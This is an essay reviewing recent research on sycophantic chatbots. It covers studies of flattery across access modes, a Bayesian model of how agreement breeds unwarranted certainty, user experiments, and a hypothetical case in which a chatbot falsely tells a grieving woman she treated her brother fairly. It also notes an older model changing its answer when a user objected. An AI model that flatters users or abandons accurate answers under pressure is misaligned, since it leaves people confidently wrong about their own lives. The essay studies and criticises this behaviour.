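The newest comparison, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), covers 57,000 replies from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, collected both through the public websites and through the interfaces that programmers and most researchers use. Replies on the websites were generally more sycophantic, so earlier studies may have underestimated how much sycophancy the public encounters. But DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one test, which presents the same quarrel from both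 sides and checks whether the model clears whoever is asking. It did so in 82.3 percent of cases through the programmers' interface and 43 percent on the website.

In one of these quarrels, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. If a model answers each of them that they did nothing wrong, it appears to favor whoever is typing. This test detects flattery without anyone having to decide who was right. However, the models could answer only that the user was or wasn't to blame, so a model would also have failed if it cleared both people in a quarrel where neither could reasonably be blamed.

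### How agreement becomes certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly by telling her what she wants to hear, provided she doesn't realise how it selects what it presents to her.

Their model starts with a person who has some evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis, h\*, which she shares with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would draw its next piece of evidence, d₁, from the way the world actually is. A sycophantic one draws it from the way the world would be if h\* were true. The person can't tell the difference, so in both cases she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

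p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Suppose 100 people have each quarrelled with a sister, and all have the same evidence, which makes it 60 percent likely that the sister was at fault. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that it was her fault, and 40 that it was their own. Suppose also that each further incident has a three in four chance of pointing to the person really at fault. Hearing of one incident that counts against the sister should raise someone's estimate that she was at fault from 60 to 82 percent, and hearing of three should raise it to 98 percent. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 people would eventually reach the correct answer. With a sycophantic one, about 60 become certain that the sister was at fault and about 40 become certain that she wasn't, whatever really happened, so the group ends up more confident but no more accurate.

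The model fits a real quarrel imperfectly. A chatbot knows only what the user has told it about her sister, so it can't tell her about new incidents, and a careful user should realise this. But it can offer interpretations, or claims about what people who behave like the sister usually intend, and users may well treat these as evidence.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a much less personal question. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with GPT-5.1 supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Among those who used the ordinary chatbot, only 5.9 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Among those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. Most people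 in the second group still didn't find the rule. Many probably learned only that their first guess was wrong, which is some progress if a false belief is worse than no belief.

*Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, participants had to decide whether to tell a friend, just before her wedding, that her fiancé had been unfaithful. Each of 31 people in Korea discussed three such dilemmas with GPT-4o, which praised their choice in one conversation, said in another that any choice was valid, and raised considerations on both sides in the third. Their confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after praise, 8.4 after being told that any choice was valid, and 4.7 after the balanced conversation. They were also more open to other views after the balanced conversation, scoring 5.2 on a 7-point measure of undogmatic thinking, compared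 with 4.1 after praise and 4.3 after being told that any choice was valid.

Participants changed their choice in only 3.2 percent of the conversations, so the replies mainly affected how they held their opinions. One participant said that after some praise there seemed to be no need to keep talking. The evidence is modest, since there were only 31 participants and the dilemmas were imaginary, but it suggests that flattery may harm people partly by making them stop thinking too soon.

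### Surer, but more mistaken?

People can become surer without becoming more mistaken. In the experiments with imagined dilemmas, people's judgments could at least be compared with a crowd's verdict, and affirming replies moved them away from it. The live chats had no such standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, say they asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. Nobody knows which of the 800 participants had behaved badly. The flattering chatbot may have given the more accurate verdict to those who hadn't.

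The study also compared affirming conversations only with critical ones. Judging by the percentages in the table, people in the live chats rated themselves at about 5.2 after affirming conversations and 4.2 after critical ones. If they would have rated themselves at 5.0 without any chatbot, criticism caused most of the difference, and some blameless people may have been left feeling guilty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, but report that participants often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

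Two other findings suggest some caution about concluding that flattery leaves people worse off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a study of 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). One conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. The paper acknowledges that matters closer to a person's identity may be different, and a quarrel with one's sister is surely different from a question with a correct answer.

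### Relationships that nobody mends

One complaint against a chatbot that flatters people about their quarrels is that they lose relationships they could have mended. This is a loss on nearly every theory of well-being, since friends and relatives give people pleasure, most people want to be close to them, and most objective lists of what is good for people include friendship.

Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they were willing to do immediately after a conversation. They did not check whether people later apologised, whether the other person would have forgiven them, or whether the relationship was worth saving. Quoyle, in the novel *The Shipping News*, needed to leave his contemptuous wife rather than apologise to her. Flattery might not have helped him either, because a system that affirmed whatever he thought would have praised his loyalty to her.

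Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues come closer to measuring what happens to relationships. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters regularly with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Afterward, those with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain much of the difference in satisfaction. A friend who is tired, or who remembers the last time the same thing happened, may seem less understanding than a chatbot that always agrees.

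The flattering chatbot affected people's general mood no differently from the other two. A hedonist could therefore say that it hadn't yet harmed them, while someone who ties well-being to satisfaction with one's life might count the small drop in social satisfaction. But the study lasted only three weeks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed 2,302 British participants for a similar time. About three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o said they had taken its advice. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, and none of these studies measures how well a whole life goes.

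### When there is nothing left to mend

The other complaint is that flattery leaves people with a false picture of their own lives. To see whether that matters in itself, we need a case where no relationship is at stake. Suppose Joan had a bitter argument with her brother about who was looking after their father, and he died soon afterwards. Years later she asks a chatbot whether she had been unfair to her brother. She had been, because she left nearly all the work to him and then criticised how he did it. The chatbot says she did everything anyone could have asked, and she feels better for the rest of her life.

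A hedonist should say the reply was good for Joan. On Sumner's theory, whether it was good for her depends on how she would see her life if she knew how unfair she had been. On a desire theory, it depends on whether she wanted an answer or only comfort, and we can't tell which from her question. If the knowledge claim is true, she lost something whatever she wanted, since she is now wrong about how she treated one of the most important people in her life.

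Suppose instead that Joan had been perfectly fair. The reply is then true, but a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot would have given it anyway. If the chatbot affirms 95 percent of people who were in the right and 51 percent of those who were in the wrong, someone who was 50 percent sure that she was in the right should become only 65 percent sure after it affirms her. If it affirmed just 10 percent of those in the wrong, she could be 90 percent sure. So flattery also makes honest praise less valuable to people who deserve it. Joan may end up with a true belief that she doesn't know to be true. Hawkins would say that this is as good for her as knowledge, while Hurka would say that it is worth somewhat less.

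A flattering chatbot may be less bad for Joan than a flattering husband in one respect. A husband who deceives his wife also damages their marriage. The chatbot has no comparable relationship with her to damage, so her false belief resembles an honest mistake. This is less reassuring if she thinks of the chatbot as a friend who would tell her if she had behaved badly, because then she is wrong about that too.

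### Tact and frankness

None of this means that a chatbot should be harsh, because some people who ask whether they were to blame already blame themselves far too much. If Joan had nursed both her father and her brother and still thought she had neglected them, reassurance would make her picture of her life more accurate. A system trained only to avoid flattery could easily be too critical in such a case. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents a method for reducing flattery, therefore also reports how often models become too critical, and doesn't claim to identify the best reply to a user.

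A chatbot can also acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that she was right. Ryu and colleagues note that people in distress may need support before they can think critically about what they did. When Yu and Rau showed about 1,000 people replies with five degrees of approval, trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust flattering chatbots more, but they compared flattery with disapproval, not with mild support, which may explain the different results. Flattery may also be easier to notice in a questionnaire about a prepared scenario than in a conversation about one's own marriage. In another study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people discussed their own situation with three chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one over a neutral one and a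 challenging one.

A chatbot that has heard only one side of a conflict often can't honestly say who was at fault. Anthropic says that Claude should be like a brilliant friend who will "speak frankly to a person about their situation", but that it shouldn't, for example, declare a user's partner to be "definitely gaslighting" them based only on the user's account. Anthropic also describes a user who asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described a lot of anxious thoughts during the conversation. That answer is tactful and more accurate than a yes or a no.

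Anthropic says it avoids flattery because flattery may harm people's well-being in the long term. A hedonist could accept this reason, and it applies to most of the quarrels people bring to a chatbot. But it doesn't explain why Joan should get a frank answer about her brother if a false answer would comfort her for life.
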